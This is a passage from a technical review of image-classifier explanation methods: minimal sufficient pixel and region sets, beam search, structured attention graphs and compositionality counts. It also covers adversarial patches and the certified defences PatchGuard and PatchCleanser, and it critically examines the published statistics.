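The networks were slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on the full pictures, by 0.012 to 0.035 on average. Four people who classified 100 of the reduced pictures averaged 19.2% accuracy, compared with about 94% for people on complete CIFAR-10 pictures and 10% for guessing. On ImageNet, Inception v3 reached 71.4% accuracy when trained and tested on a selected 10% of each picture's pixels, and about 77.5% on full pictures.

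### Evidence in the data or a product of the search?

Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels are real statistical patterns in the datasets, because new networks trained on them can classify unseen pictures. This argument has a gap, because the search selects pixels according to the class that a trained network predicts, so the positions of the remaining pixels may indicate that class. A new network could then learn to classify pictures from these positions and ignore the colours.

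Carter and colleagues ran the search on the predicted class rather than the true class so that it would not reveal the correct label of misclassified pictures. But the prediction was correct on more than 92% of the test pictures. A new network that only reproduced the old network's predictions would be almost exactly as accurate as the old one, and the table shows such a match in accuracy. A control could keep the positions of the surviving pixels but make them all the same colour. If accuracy stayed high, the positions alone would be enough to identify the class.

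Random pixels avoid this problem because their positions reveal nothing about the class. Networks trained on them reached 50% to 54% accuracy, about five times the rate for guessing, so 51 scattered pixels contain usable evidence, probably including the overall colour of the scene. It is unclear how much of the remaining 40 points comes from better pixels and how much from the search.

The transfer tests suggest that most of what makes a subset sufficient is specific to the trained network used in the search. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy. On the same subsets, a second ResNet18, trained the same way from a different random start, reached only 25.8%, while ResNet20 reached 29.2% and VGG16 reached 27.5%. These accuracies are above the 10% for random pixels, so the networks share some of the evidence. The specificity is unsurprising, because there are more than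 10^86 ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024 and the search looks for those that suit one network.

The algorithm also affects where the selected pixels fall. For ResNet20, they clustered along the bottom edge of the image, which Carter and colleagues traced to how the search broke ties. The gradient version produced clusters around the edges on the same dataset. Each subset passes the threshold, but a heatmap of the selected pixels' positions partly reflects the search algorithm.

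Two remedies made the subsets larger. Carter and colleagues consider this an improvement because people classified larger subsets more accurately. The first remedy was to average the logits of several networks, which raised accuracy on full pictures from 95.2% to 96.1% with five ResNet18s. The second was to blank out a random 20% of the pixels during training and testing. This lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points on ordinary pictures but raised it by 5.3 to 6.3 points on pictures with noise, blur and other corruptions. A network trained to resist adversarial attacks still had subsets that looked meaningless.

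The gain on corrupted pictures is useful in itself. The larger subsets are weaker evidence of better reasoning, at least for the averaged networks. A subset that is enough for one network to classify an image is rarely enough for the others, so a subset that works for all five will tend to be larger even if each network relies on the same tiny areas as before.

Subset size is also an unreliable sign of a mistake. In the CIFAR-10 study, misclassified pictures had smaller subsets than correctly classified ones. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) compared minimal sufficient sets across newer architectures and found larger sets for misclassified pictures. The sets also differed in size and position between architectures, with the convolutional ConvNeXt and the transformer EVA differing most from the others.

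A sufficient set shows that this network, with this fill, gives the class when only these regions are visible. It does not show that the network depends on them in the complete picture, where other regions may also be sufficient. One more run can test this by hiding the set and leaving everything else visible. If the confidence stays high, the set is sufficient but replaceable, and finding the alternatives requires a search that returns several sets. Repeating the original test with a second fill and a separately trained copy of the network takes two more runs, and would have shown that most of the CIFAR-10 subsets were specific to one network.

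## Beam search for several sufficient sets of regions

A greedy search returns one set of regions even when several different sets would each be sufficient. Beam search extends several partial sets at once, so it can return more than one. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole et al., 2020) used beam search to measure how often a convolutional network can reach the same classification from different parts of a photograph.

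### Extending several sets at once

Shitole and colleagues divided each picture into a 7 × 7 grid. They called a set of regions sufficient if, with everything else hidden, it gave at least 90% of the complete picture's class confidence, and minimal if no smaller part of it did. The threshold is relative, so a picture with a confidence of 0.40 needs only 0.36. With a beam of width w, the search works as follows:

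1. Rank the 49 regions with a heatmap, and start w sets from the w highest-ranked regions.
2. Extend each set in 15 ways, by adding each of the 15 highest-ranked regions that it does not yet contain.
3. Run the network on all these candidates and keep the w with the highest confidence.
4. Repeat until the sets pass the threshold.

In the image where backward elimination failed, D alone is enough, and so are A and B together. A beam of width 3 starts with A, B and D. D passes immediately, and A passes once the search adds B, so beam search can return both D and the pair.

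Each round takes up to 15w runs of the network, where w is the beam width. Growing a set from one region to ten takes nine rounds. That is about 405 runs at width 3 and 2,025 at width 15, compared with 445 for forward selection.

As with forward selection, the finished sets may need pruning. For a ten-region set, hiding each region in turn takes ten runs of the classifier, while testing every smaller non-empty subset takes 1,022. Hiding one region at a time is enough only if showing more regions never lowers the confidence.

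The search can also miss sufficient sets. Since it considers only the 15 highest-ranked regions outside the current set, a set of ten can contain only regions from the heatmap's top 24. If the heatmap ranks one of two redundant goldfish high and the other near the bottom, the search never tests the second fish. The beam can also fill up with small variations on one strong set, while two halves of an object drop out in the first round because neither is useful alone. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) describes a similar problem in the search for logical formulas that describe what a unit responds to. Beam search sometimes missed the best formula because it could not undo an early choice.

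### Most pictures have a small sufficient set

For the convolutional network VGG, beam search found a sufficient set of at most ten regions, or 20% of the picture, in about 80% of the ImageNet validation photographs. Heatmaps from Grad-CAM and from I-GOS, which optimises a mask using gradients, led to such a set in about 50%. Because beam search can miss sets, 80% is a lower limit for this network and fill.

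The comparison favours beam search because the search selects sets by the same confidence that the test measures. Earlier tests favoured MoXI for the same reason. The 50% is the share of photographs for which the top of that ranking is enough, and the other photographs may still have a small sufficient set.

It is unclear how many photographs the experiment used. Shitole and colleagues report using the whole validation set of 50,000, but a later review by the same group, *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), gives 5,000. The difference hardly matters for the main result, because even with 5,000 photographs the sampling error on the 80% figure is about half a percentage point.

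The choice of fill matters more. The main experiments set hidden pixels to zero. When the fill was a heavily blurred copy of the image instead, small sets of regions were sufficient for more of the photographs. Shitole and colleagues attribute this to the absence of false edges, but blur also leaves some evidence in the hidden regions, so either could explain the improvement.

Shitole and colleagues conclude that the network can usually classify an image from local information. But their search does not require the chosen regions to touch, so a set of ten may be scattered across the image. A useful control would be to run the same search for a wrong class. If ten regions of a goldfinch photograph could often raise "teapot" to the same confidence, we would learn little about how the network recognizes the goldfinch from the existence of a small set.

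### How many different sets?

Many of the sets that beam search finds differ by only one or two regions, so Shitole and colleagues counted the sets in each image twice, first allowing no two sets to share a region and then allowing any two to share at most one. The table below combines the averages and the share of images with each number of sets, which they report in separate tables, for a beam of width 15.

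| Overlap allowed | Mean | Variance | Most common number | One set | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87 | 1.01 | 2 | 79% | 15% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| One region | 4.51 | 7.22 | 3 | 59% | 16% | 8% | 5% | 2% |

The two halves of this table contradict each other. If 79% of images have one set, the most common number is 1, not 2. The listed shares also add only 1.19 to the mean. To reach 1.87, the remaining 3% of images would need about 23 separate sets each, which would push the variance above 13, but the reported variance is 1.01. Rounding cannot explain a gap this large. The second row has the same problem, because only 8% of images have three sets, which is listed as the most common number.

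As described, a search with beam width w returns at most w sets, but the paper reports a mean of 4.18 sets for width 3 when sets may share one region. The program must have kept searching after the first sets passed, or combined several searches, but the paper describes neither.

The shares of images are probably more reliable than the averages. The 2021 review states that about 30% of images have more than one set when an overlap of one region is allowed. That is close to the 31% in the second row, and it could not be true if three were the most common number of sets. If the shares are right, about 18% of images have at least two sets with no region in common, and the search could find only one set in most images. The paper concludes from the averages that an image has about two sets without overlap and five with an overlap of one region. This conclusion should not be relied on until someone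 recounts the sets.

Even 18% is enough to make a single heatmap misleading for many pictures.

### Structured attention graphs

A list of sufficient sets works like a logical rule, such as "D, or A and B together". Shitole and colleagues draw the list as a structured attention graph. They choose three sets with as little overlap as possible and show each as a small picture with the classifier's confidence. Below each set they draw the pictures that result from hiding one of its regions, then a second, and so on. They stop extending a branch when the confidence falls below 40%.

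In one example, VGG mistook a seashore for a shopping cart because of a fence along the coast. The fence alone gave "shopping cart" a confidence of 52%, and adding its reflection raised this to above 83%. The reflection alone was not enough to produce the mistake.

A reader can also calculate the interaction between two regions from the graph. The four terms are the confidences for a set containing both regions, the set with each region hidden separately, and the set with both hidden. But if hiding either region takes the confidence below 40%, the graph stops before it reaches the picture with both hidden. It therefore omits the fourth term for the regions that depend on each other most strongly, and calculating their interaction takes one extra run per pair.

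To test whether the graph helps people, Shitole and colleagues divided 60 engineering students among three displays: the graph, an I-GOS heatmap and a Grad-CAM heatmap. For each of ten photographs, students compared two partly hidden versions and predicted which one the network would classify with higher confidence. Students with the graph averaged 8.6 correct answers, compared with 5.4 for I-GOS, 5.3 for Grad-CAM and the 5 expected from guessing.

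The students could click on either version to highlight the pictures in the graph that shared regions with it. Another 40 students tested the display either without highlighting or with highlighting but only the starting sets. Both groups did significantly worse than those with the full display, although the graph without highlighting still led to better results than either heatmap. According to the 2021 review, accuracy rose from 57% before students saw the graph to 86% afterwards, and they took about 70% longer to answer. An earlier version of the display had not improved their accuracy, largely because they spent so long matching pictures by eye.

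These results show that the graph helps people answer this kind of question. They are weaker evidence that people understood the network better, because the graph lists confidences for partly hidden pictures and the highlighting marks the most similar ones. A student could read off a likely answer without any general idea of how the network works, which the heatmaps did not allow. According to the review, the test used images with several explanations, so the benefit may be smaller for the majority of photographs, where the search finds only one.

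### Counting the subsets that keep some confidence

Two networks can have sufficient sets of the same size and still combine the regions inside them differently. Jiang, Khorram and Li measured this in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022, published at CVPR 2024). They ran a beam search of width 5 on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, again with a 7 × 7 grid and a 90% threshold, but filled the hidden regions with blur. They then removed regions one at a time from each sufficient set, continued from every subset that kept at least half of the full image's confidence, and counted these subsets.

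Suppose a minimal set has four regions and the classifier's confidence depends only on how many of them are visible. The figures below are invented and give that confidence as a percentage of its value for the full image.

| How the regions combine | One visible | Two visible | Three visible | All four | Subsets that keep at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All needed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 92% | 0 |
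| Additive | 23% | 46% | 69% | 92% | 4 |
| Diminishing returns | 50% | 75% | 88% | 92% | 14 |

Jiang and colleagues call a network "compositional" if it builds its confidence jointly from many regions, so that removing a few lowers the confidence only slightly. They compare this to a linear or sublinear sum, which means that the regions in a set are roughly additive or partly redundant. A "disjunctive" network can reach high confidence from any of several small sets of regions, but the confidence from each set falls quickly when a region is removed. The regions within a set are therefore complementary, and the sets are redundant with one another.

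In a photograph of a harvester, for example, each of three small sets of regions alone produced between 116% and 135% of a disjunctive network's confidence on the complete picture. The rest of the picture must therefore have lowered the network's confidence, which the simple "D, or A and B" rule cannot represent.

The table compares two older convolutional networks with ConvNeXt-T, a small, newer convolutional network, and Swin-T, a vision transformer of similar size. The "available" column is a rough estimate of how many subsets each network would have per photograph if every set had the average size.

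| Network | Sets per image | Mean set size | Available subsets | Subsets that keep at least 80% | Subsets that keep at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 6.93 | 7.17 | 998 | 27 | 330 |
| ResNet50 | 6.76 | 7.28 | 1,051 | 54 | 297 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.28 | 6.14 | 725 | 980 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.90 | 8.01 | 2,294 | 222 | 7,268 |

The later study reports more sets than Shitole and colleagues, probably because it allows more overlap between sets. In one of its plots, sets can share up to half of their regions.

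Jiang and colleagues conclude that ConvNeXt and ordinary vision transformers are compositional, and that VGG19 and ResNet50 are more disjunctive. They found that transformers trained to imitate a convolutional network also became more disjunctive. In the transformer DeiT-S, this training lowered the count at 50% from 2,408 to 468 and the mean set size from 7.72 to 5.77.

### Averages that may depend on a few large sets

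A set of s regions has 2^s subsets, including itself and the empty set. Each extra region doubles the number of subsets, so the average count depends heavily on the largest sets. A set of six has 64 subsets, while a set of 20 has more than a million. If one photograph out of 5,000 had a set of 20 and every subset kept half the confidence, that photograph alone would add about 210 to the average.

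ConvNeXt-T's published average is 5,360 subsets per photograph at the 50% level, over seven times the 725 that would exist if all its sets had the average size. Swin-T's average is more than three times the 2,294 expected on the same assumption. Much larger sets in some photographs could explain the excess. Repeated counting could too, because the search can reach the same subset by removing regions A and B in either order, and the description does not mention merging duplicates. In either case, the average is a poor guide to a typical photograph.

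Jiang and colleagues checked some of the differences by training several networks three times from different random starts. Swin-T averaged 6,349 subsets (standard deviation 488), DeiT-S averaged 3,731 (1,257), and a ResNet50 with modern training averaged 214 (68). The gap between the transformers and the ResNet50 therefore didn't come from one unusual training run. But all the runs used the same photographs, so a small group of photographs with very many subsets could have raised the transformer averages each time.

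The median count would better describe the typical photograph. It would also help to compare only sets of equal size and report the share of their subsets that keep half the confidence. A set of seven has 126 subsets other than itself and the empty set, so a result such as "40 of 126" would be comparable across networks. The program has already computed these confidences, so the comparison needs no new runs.

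The fill also changed the results. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the blur with zeros, the number of subsets at 50% fell from 5,360 to 769 for ConvNeXt-T and from 7,268 to 1,374 for Swin-T. ResNet50 fell only from 297 to 234. The order of the three networks stayed the same, but ConvNeXt-T went from having 18 times as many subsets as ResNet50 to just over three times as many.

Blur may have helped the newer networks recognise the class from the hidden regions, so a subset had to add less. Alternatively, zeros may have created edges that disrupted these networks more. Recording the confidence for a fully blurred image would help distinguish these explanations. Because all the thresholds are fractions of a confidence, the count also depends on how steeply softmax turns logits into probabilities, which can differ between networks with similar accuracy.

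### The effect of batch normalisation

To find out what made ConvNeXt-T different, Jiang and colleagues changed its design step by step. They first reduced its filters to 3 × 3, which lowered the count at 50% from 5,360 to 3,090. They then changed the normalisation, which keeps activations within a usable range. Batch normalisation rescales each channel (the output of one filter across the picture) separately, while layer and group normalisation calculate the scale across several channels of the picture being classified.

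The table gives results for ConvNeXt-T with small filters and for Swin-T with smaller attention windows. The figures for Swin-T with batch normalisation come from the version that Jiang and colleagues published at CVPR.

| Design | Normalisation | ImageNet accuracy | Sets per image | Mean set size | At least 80% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | Layer | 81.3% | 9.31 | 6.56 | 526 | 3,090 |
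| ConvNeXt-T | Group | 82.0% | 6.60 | 7.96 | 472 | 7,477 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Batch | 80.8% | 9.31 | 6.50 | 64 | 673 |
| Swin-T | Layer | 81.1% | 8.11 | 7.46 | 139 | 4,276 |
| Swin-T | Group | 81.1% | 6.57 | 9.42 | 208 | 7,039 |
| Swin-T | Batch | 80.6% | 9.40 | 7.18 | 43 | 943 |

This is stronger evidence than the comparison between ResNet50 and Swin-T. ConvNeXt-T has the same number of sets with batch normalisation as with layer normalisation, and their mean size is almost the same at 6.50 and 6.56. By the rough estimate used above, only about 4% fewer subsets are available with batch normalisation, yet the number counted falls by 78%. It also falls by 78% in Swin-T, where the estimated number of available subsets is again similar. The increase with group normalisation is harder to interpret because the sets also grow.

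A few large sets could still have an effect even when the means are equal. Ten sets split equally between sizes 6 and 7 have a mean size of 6.5 and 960 subsets in total, while nine sets of size 5 and one of size 20 have the same mean but over a million subsets. Jiang and colleagues did not list repeated training runs for the ConvNeXt variants, and their test with zeros as the fill did not include the batch-normalised networks. The effect of normalisation is plausible and appears in two designs, but its size therefore remains uncertain.

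Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation lets a few channels with large activations dominate the decision, so losing one feature has a greater effect. Their plots of the last block support this, because the strongest channels stand out more with batch normalisation. They regard this dominance as a preference that develops during training.

Normalisation may also matter after training. Batch normalisation normally uses a fixed scale during classification, but layer normalisation recalculates its scale for each picture. If hiding regions weakens the activations, layer normalisation can therefore amplify what remains and keep the confidence high. Reusing the complete picture's scale for the partly hidden versions would test this. If the count then fell sharply, much of the apparent compositionality would come from rescaling instead of learned features.

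Besides normalisation, training may also influence the results. Three versions of ResNet50 with modern training had 9.5 to 11.0 sufficient sets per photograph, versus 6.8 for the older version, but their counts at 50% rose only to 332–592. Better training may therefore give a convolutional network more alternative sets without making it nearly as compositional as ConvNeXt-T by this measure.

### Do different networks accept the same regions?

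Jiang and colleagues also tested whether regions that matter to one network are useful to another. They made a heatmap for the first network and used it for an insertion test on the second. They scaled the area under the curve so that 0 is the second network's confidence on a fully blurred image and 1 is its confidence on the unblurred image.

With their own heatmaps, ConvNeXt-T and VGG19 both scored about 0.94. ConvNeXt-T scored 0.82 with heatmaps made for VGG19, while VGG19 scored 0.65 with heatmaps made for ConvNeXt-T. Most of the evidence VGG19 uses therefore also works for the newer ConvNeXt-T, but less of ConvNeXt-T's evidence works for VGG19. This is consistent with VGG19 relying on a smaller range of features.

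The scores are much higher than the transfer that Carter and colleagues found for subsets of single pixels. The heatmaps here had a resolution of 28 × 28, so they revealed larger patches, and the insertion test continues until most of the picture is visible. Coarse regions probably transfer better because they contain recognisable features, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to establish this.

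### Later uses and attempts to repeat the results

Later work has adopted the search and the definition more often than it has checked the counts. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, applied beam search to SLIC segments, using blur to replace the removed segments and the same 90% threshold. They matched the segments to labelled object parts, which turned each set into a rule such as "head, wing and beak", then searched for a short list of rules that covered as many photographs of a class as possible. The method worked with ResNet50, DenseNet and VGG19. The results show that the sets can be summarised across photographs, but the labels introduce some error, since about 84% of the segments received the correct part on average. Tadepalli was also one of Shitole's co-authors, so this is not an independent replication.

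*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) refines the definition by requiring sets to remain sufficient under several different fills and by adding a condition on the network's confidence as well as its predicted class. The choice of blur or zeros changed the subset counts considerably, so it would be sensible to require a set to pass with both. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (September 2026) still uses minimal sufficient sets of pixels, but requires only that the predicted class stay the same.

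The comparison of minimal sufficient sets by Kelly and colleagues is the closest independent evidence on architecture, but it did not count subsets, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the finding about batch normalisation. No independent repeat of the original counts seems to have been published. A repeat could start with 500 photographs and the two ConvNeXt variants, and take one sufficient set of exactly six regions from each photograph where both networks have one. Testing all 64 subsets of the six regions, once with blur and once with zeros, would take at most 128,000 runs for both networks together. Storing the logits would also allow every interaction within each set to be calculated, so the comparison would no longer depend on a confidence threshold.

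## How adversarial patches relate to region interactions

A search for decisive regions shows or hides parts of the original picture. An adversarial patch instead changes a decision by filling one small area with content optimised to mislead the network, while leaving most of the picture visible.

### What a patch does

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) used a printed sticker to change how VGG16 classified a scene. They photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and the network classified the image as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added the sticker to the table, it classified the image as "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had optimised the sticker to make "toaster" likely on average over many photographs, with the sticker at random positions, sizes and angles, so it did not depend on this scene.

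Like an occluder, an adversarial patch hides the evidence in one part of an image, but it also adds new content. Comparing the patched image with the original measures both effects together. Comparing it with a copy that has a grey square of the same size in the same place isolates the effect of the patch's content. Brown and colleagues used a picture of a real toaster as their control, and it changed the classifier's decision much less often than the optimised patch did.

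The paper reports success rates for a range of patch sizes, each tested on 400 random ImageNet photographs with the patch at a random position. The networks were Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. Larger patches worked more reliably, but the paper shows this only as curves, without percentages in the text. With 400 photographs, each point on a curve has a standard error of up to 2.5 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring points could be due to chance.

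Brown and colleagues suggest that adversarial patches exploit how people build classification tasks. A photograph may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so the network has to learn which object is most salient, and the patch is more salient to it than any real object. If this is right, a patch placed beside a banana outscores the banana, and the network may still recognise the banana as well as before.

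The published confidences don't show whether the patch changed the "banana" logit. A confidence of 99% for "toaster" means that its logit is at least 4.6 above the "banana" logit, and the patch could produce that gap by raising the "toaster" logit alone.

### A patch needs no interaction

Suppose a network scores each cell of a 7 × 7 grid separately and adds up the results, so its logits are additive. In every cell, the true class scores 2 higher than a particular wrong class. A patch then covers four cells. The other 45 still give the true class a total lead of 90, so the wrong class outscores it overall if it leads by more than 22.5 in each patched cell. The attack can therefore succeed even though the interaction between the patch and the rest of the image is zero.

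The network is vulnerable because a single cell can contribute any amount of evidence. If the network caps each cell's evidence at 10 in either direction, the four patched cells can contribute at most 40 against 90 from the remaining cells, and the patch fails whatever it contains. An attacker would then need to patch nine cells, which could contribute 90 against the remaining 80. The cap is nonlinear, but it applies to each cell separately, so the logits remain additive across cells.

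*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) describes an existing defence, Clipped BagNet, which passes each local logit u of a BagNet through tanh(0.05u − 1), whose output lies between −1 and 1. At each position that the patch can affect, a wrong class's clipped logit can therefore exceed the true class's by at most 2.

Capping the local logits can lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, limiting them to between 0 and 5 reduced BagNet-17's accuracy from 95.9% to 87.9%, because relatively few of its local predictions are correct and these must be large to decide the result. The same limit lowered ResNet-50's accuracy only from 99.6% to 99.0%, but it protects ResNet-50 much less because a patch can affect most of that network's local logits.

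### What wide receptive fields add

The units in ResNet-50's last convolutional layer have receptive fields of 483 × 483 pixels, larger than the input image. To see how this affects an attack, Xiang and colleagues placed adversarial patches covering 3% of the image on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They recorded the network's final prediction and the class that each position in the last convolutional feature map would predict alone.

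| Dataset | Wrong local predictions, original | Wrong local predictions, patched | Wrong final predictions, patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.9% | 84.4% | 99.9% |
| ImageNette | 15.3% | 56.4% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 67.0% | 95.5% |

On ImageNet, the patch made an extra 24.5% of the local predictions wrong, or about 12 of the 49 positions in ResNet-50's last grid for a 224-pixel image. A patch of this size is about 39 pixels wide and can overlap at most nine of the corresponding 32-pixel cells, so it must have changed some predictions at positions it did not cover. Its influence still weakens with distance, because each unit depends much more on the centre of its receptive field than on the edges.

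The patch could affect local logits at distant positions without interacting with the image content there, by adding a fixed amount to each logit whatever the scene contains. The study also found extremely large local logits for the wrong class, which fits this additive explanation.

A wide receptive field lets a patch suppress evidence from a distant part of the image. If a rectified unit responds to a dog's ear, a patch 100 pixels away but inside the same receptive field can cancel that response without covering the ear. This cannot happen in BagNet-33, because no unit's receptive field includes both the ear and the patch.

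### A test with four images

To find out which of these mechanisms is at work, a researcher can make four versions of a scene, with the object and the patch each present or absent. The output to measure is the wrong class's logit minus the true class's logit, which is positive when the wrong class leads. The interaction is the usual four-term difference. These invented results show three different ways for an attack to succeed:

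| Case | Neither | Object only | Patch only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added evidence only | 0 | −8 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Patch weakens the object's evidence | 0 | −8 | 5 | 4 | +7 |
| Object weakens the patch's evidence | 0 | −8 | 20 | 4 | −8 |

In all three cases, the wrong class leads by 4 when the image contains both the object and the patch, so a success rate would count them equally. In the second case, however, the separate effects add up to only −3, so the attack would have failed without the interaction. Looking at the two logits separately helps explain such a result. If the object raises the true class's logit by 8 without the patch but by only 1 with it, the patch is suppressing the response to the object. The same interaction could also arise if the object strengthens the patch's effect on the wrong class.

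The sticker demonstration supplies two of the four photographs. The other two would show the table without the banana, once with the sticker and once without. Removing the banana from the real table is better than painting over it in the photograph, because a banana-shaped fill may be evidence for a banana.

In a digital version of the test, the patch must not overlap the object, or the test will mix interaction with ordinary occlusion. A grey square should replace the patch in the images without it, so that the same background is covered in all four images. Testing 100 scenes with ten patch positions each, and four images per position, takes 4,000 runs of the network. It is also useful to record the distance between the patch and the object, because an interaction that persists when they are far apart cannot come from shared borders.

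### Patches for any image and patches for one

A patch's effect in a given scene is its average effect over all scenes plus a remainder specific to that scene. Optimising a universal patch over many scenes mainly strengthens the average effect, because the scene-specific remainders tend to cancel. Optimising a patch for one photograph can strengthen either part, including a chance interaction between the patch and a particular ear or wheel. A universal patch's effect should therefore depend less on the scene, but the patch should need to be larger because it cannot exploit such chance interactions.

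Brown and colleagues report that their universal patches have to be much larger than attacks designed for one image. They cite an experiment in which changing a single pixel, 0.1% of the picture, fooled a network on most CIFAR-10 images. This comparison is weak evidence about interactions because the single-pixel attack could cause any mistake, while the patch had to produce one chosen class from random positions on larger pictures.

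Universal patches also work on networks that weren't used to design them. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) provides a benchmark of ready-made patches that researchers can apply to different photographs and networks. Much of a patch's effect therefore carries over from scene to scene, but the interaction may still be nonzero, because a universal patch could suppress the main object in every scene.

The same paper describes DT-Patch, a universal patch that changes the network's decision for some chosen classes and leaves the others alone. An additive network could also behave this way, because a patch that changes the logits by the same amounts in every picture can still change the decision in only some of them. Suppose a patch lowers the "cat" logit by 8 and raises the "toaster" logit by 5 in every picture. In a cat picture where "cat" starts at 10 and "toaster" at 0, "toaster" wins 5 to 2. In a dog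 picture where "dog" starts at 10 and "toaster" at 0, "dog" still wins 10 to 5.

A direct test needs only two images per scene, one with a grey square at a fixed position and one with the patch in its place. If the logits are additive, swapping the square for the patch changes them by the same amount in every scene. The spread of these changes across 100 scenes measures how much the patch's effect depends on its surroundings. Repeating the test with single-image patches of the same size, each moved to the other 99 scenes, would show whether their effects depend more on the scene. None of these studies reports such a comparison.

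### PatchGuard: count the affected positions and remove them

PatchGuard uses a network with small receptive fields, so that a patch can affect only a limited block of local logits. If the patch is p pixels wide, the receptive fields are r pixels wide and neighbouring fields start s pixels apart, the block's width in grid positions is

(p + r − 1)/s, rounded up

For a 32-pixel patch and BagNet-17, whose receptive fields are 17 pixels wide and start 8 pixels apart, this gives 48/8 = 6 receptive fields in each direction. A receptive field touches the patch if it starts anywhere from 16 pixels before the patch's first pixel to the patch's last pixel. Of these 48 possible starting points, every eighth is used. The patch can therefore affect 6 × 6 = 36 of the 676 local logits that BagNet-17 computes for each class on a 224-pixel image, or about 5%. With 33-pixel receptive fields, it could affect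 64.

The defence then does the following for each class:

1. Set the negative local logits to zero, so that a patch cannot subtract evidence.
2. Slide a window of 6 × 6 positions over the grid and find the place where it contains the most evidence for the class.
3. Remove that window and add up the rest.

The classifier predicts the class with the largest remaining total. In the 49-cell example, suppose the true class has evidence of 2 in every cell and the wrong class has 0. A patch gives the wrong class 1,000 in each cell of a 2 × 2 block and removes the true class's evidence there. With a 2 × 2 window, the rule removes all 4,000 from the wrong class, leaving it with 0. The true class has 90 left outside the patch, and the rule removes 8 of that, so the true class is predicted with a total of 82.

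The general proof follows the same reasoning. Let t be the wrong class's evidence outside the patched block, which the attacker cannot change. If the rule removes the patched block, t remains. If it removes another window, that window contains at least as much evidence for the wrong class as the patched block, so at most t remains. At worst, the true class loses all its evidence in the patched block and then its strongest window elsewhere. If its remaining evidence still exceeds t for every possible patch position and wrong class, no patch of that size can change the decision.

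This defence makes an additive network non-additive. Suppose two well-separated regions each contain 20 units of evidence for a class and the rest of the image contains none. If only one region is visible, the defence removes its evidence and leaves 0. If both are visible, it removes the evidence from one and leaves 20, so the interaction is +20. The defended network needs evidence from more than one place. Occluding one region at a time would therefore make both look essential, even though the underlying BagNet adds their evidence.

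### PatchCleanser: mask the picture once, then twice

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, take a different approach that works with any classifier. They hide parts of the picture itself, using a set of masks large enough that at least one mask covers the whole patch wherever it is. The default set has 36 masks in a 6 × 6 arrangement. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel picture, each mask is 64 pixels wide. The defence works as follows:

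1. Classify the picture under each mask separately. If all the predictions agree, return that class.
2. If they disagree, take each mask whose prediction differs from the majority and add every mask in the set to it in turn. If all of these two-mask predictions agree, return that class.
3. If no minority prediction passes this test, return the majority class.

Xiang and colleagues certify a clean, labelled picture by running the classifier on it under every pair of masks. If every prediction is correct, the defence will return the correct class for any single patch that the masks can cover. Each mask is also paired with itself, so 36 masks give 630 pairs of different masks and 36 single masks, or 666 runs per picture.

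The guarantee holds because a picture with the patch covered is identical to the clean picture under the same mask. Suppose mask M covers the patch. Every prediction made with M in place is then correct, which rules out each way of returning a wrong class:

- The first-round predictions cannot all agree on a wrong class, because M gives the correct one.
- A wrong minority prediction cannot pass the second round, because adding M to its mask gives the correct class and breaks the agreement.
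- A wrong majority cannot win by default. In that case M's prediction is in the minority, and all its second-round predictions are correct, so the defence returns the correct class first.

Covering the patch removes both the evidence it adds and its interactions with the scene, so the proof does not depend on the receptive field or on additivity.

Interactions between regions still determine how many images can be certified. In the goldfish picture, hiding either fish leaves the class unchanged, so the prediction may survive any single mask. A pair of masks that hides both fish changes the prediction, so the picture cannot be certified. If a patch covers one fish, the mask that removes the patch leaves the other fish visible, and the classifier predicts "goldfish". Adding a second mask over the remaining fish changes this prediction, and the defence rejects the correct answer. A third fish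 outside both masks would prevent this.

Certification also depends on how the classifier responds to the fill used for masking. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser to traffic signs with patches covering 2.4% of the image. With ordinary training, the defence certified only 1.7% of the test images for a wide convolutional network and 4.8% for ResNet-50. Training on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. The test signs were the same under both kinds of training, so most of the original failures came from unfamiliar masks rather than a lack of visible evidence. The study trained each version once and used 2,000 test images.

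### Certified accuracy by patch size

Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the proof guarantees the correct class against every patch of a given size, whatever its content and position. It is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, since an image without a certificate may still be classified correctly under every real patch. The table gives results for ImageNet, with accuracy on clean images reported for the version of each defence designed for 2% patches.

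| Defence | Network | Clean pictures | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | BagNet | 49.5% | 13.4% | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| PatchGuard | BagNet-17 | 54.6% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
| PatchCleanser | ResNetV2-50 | 81.6% | 58.4% | 53.0% | 50.0% |
| PatchCleanser | Vision transformer | 83.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |

PatchCleanser's advantage comes partly from being able to use more accurate networks, since PatchGuard cannot certify more pictures than its BagNet classifies correctly. PatchCleanser also certifies a larger share of the pictures it classifies correctly. For patches covering 2% of the image, that share is about 65% with ResNet, compared with 48% for PatchGuard.

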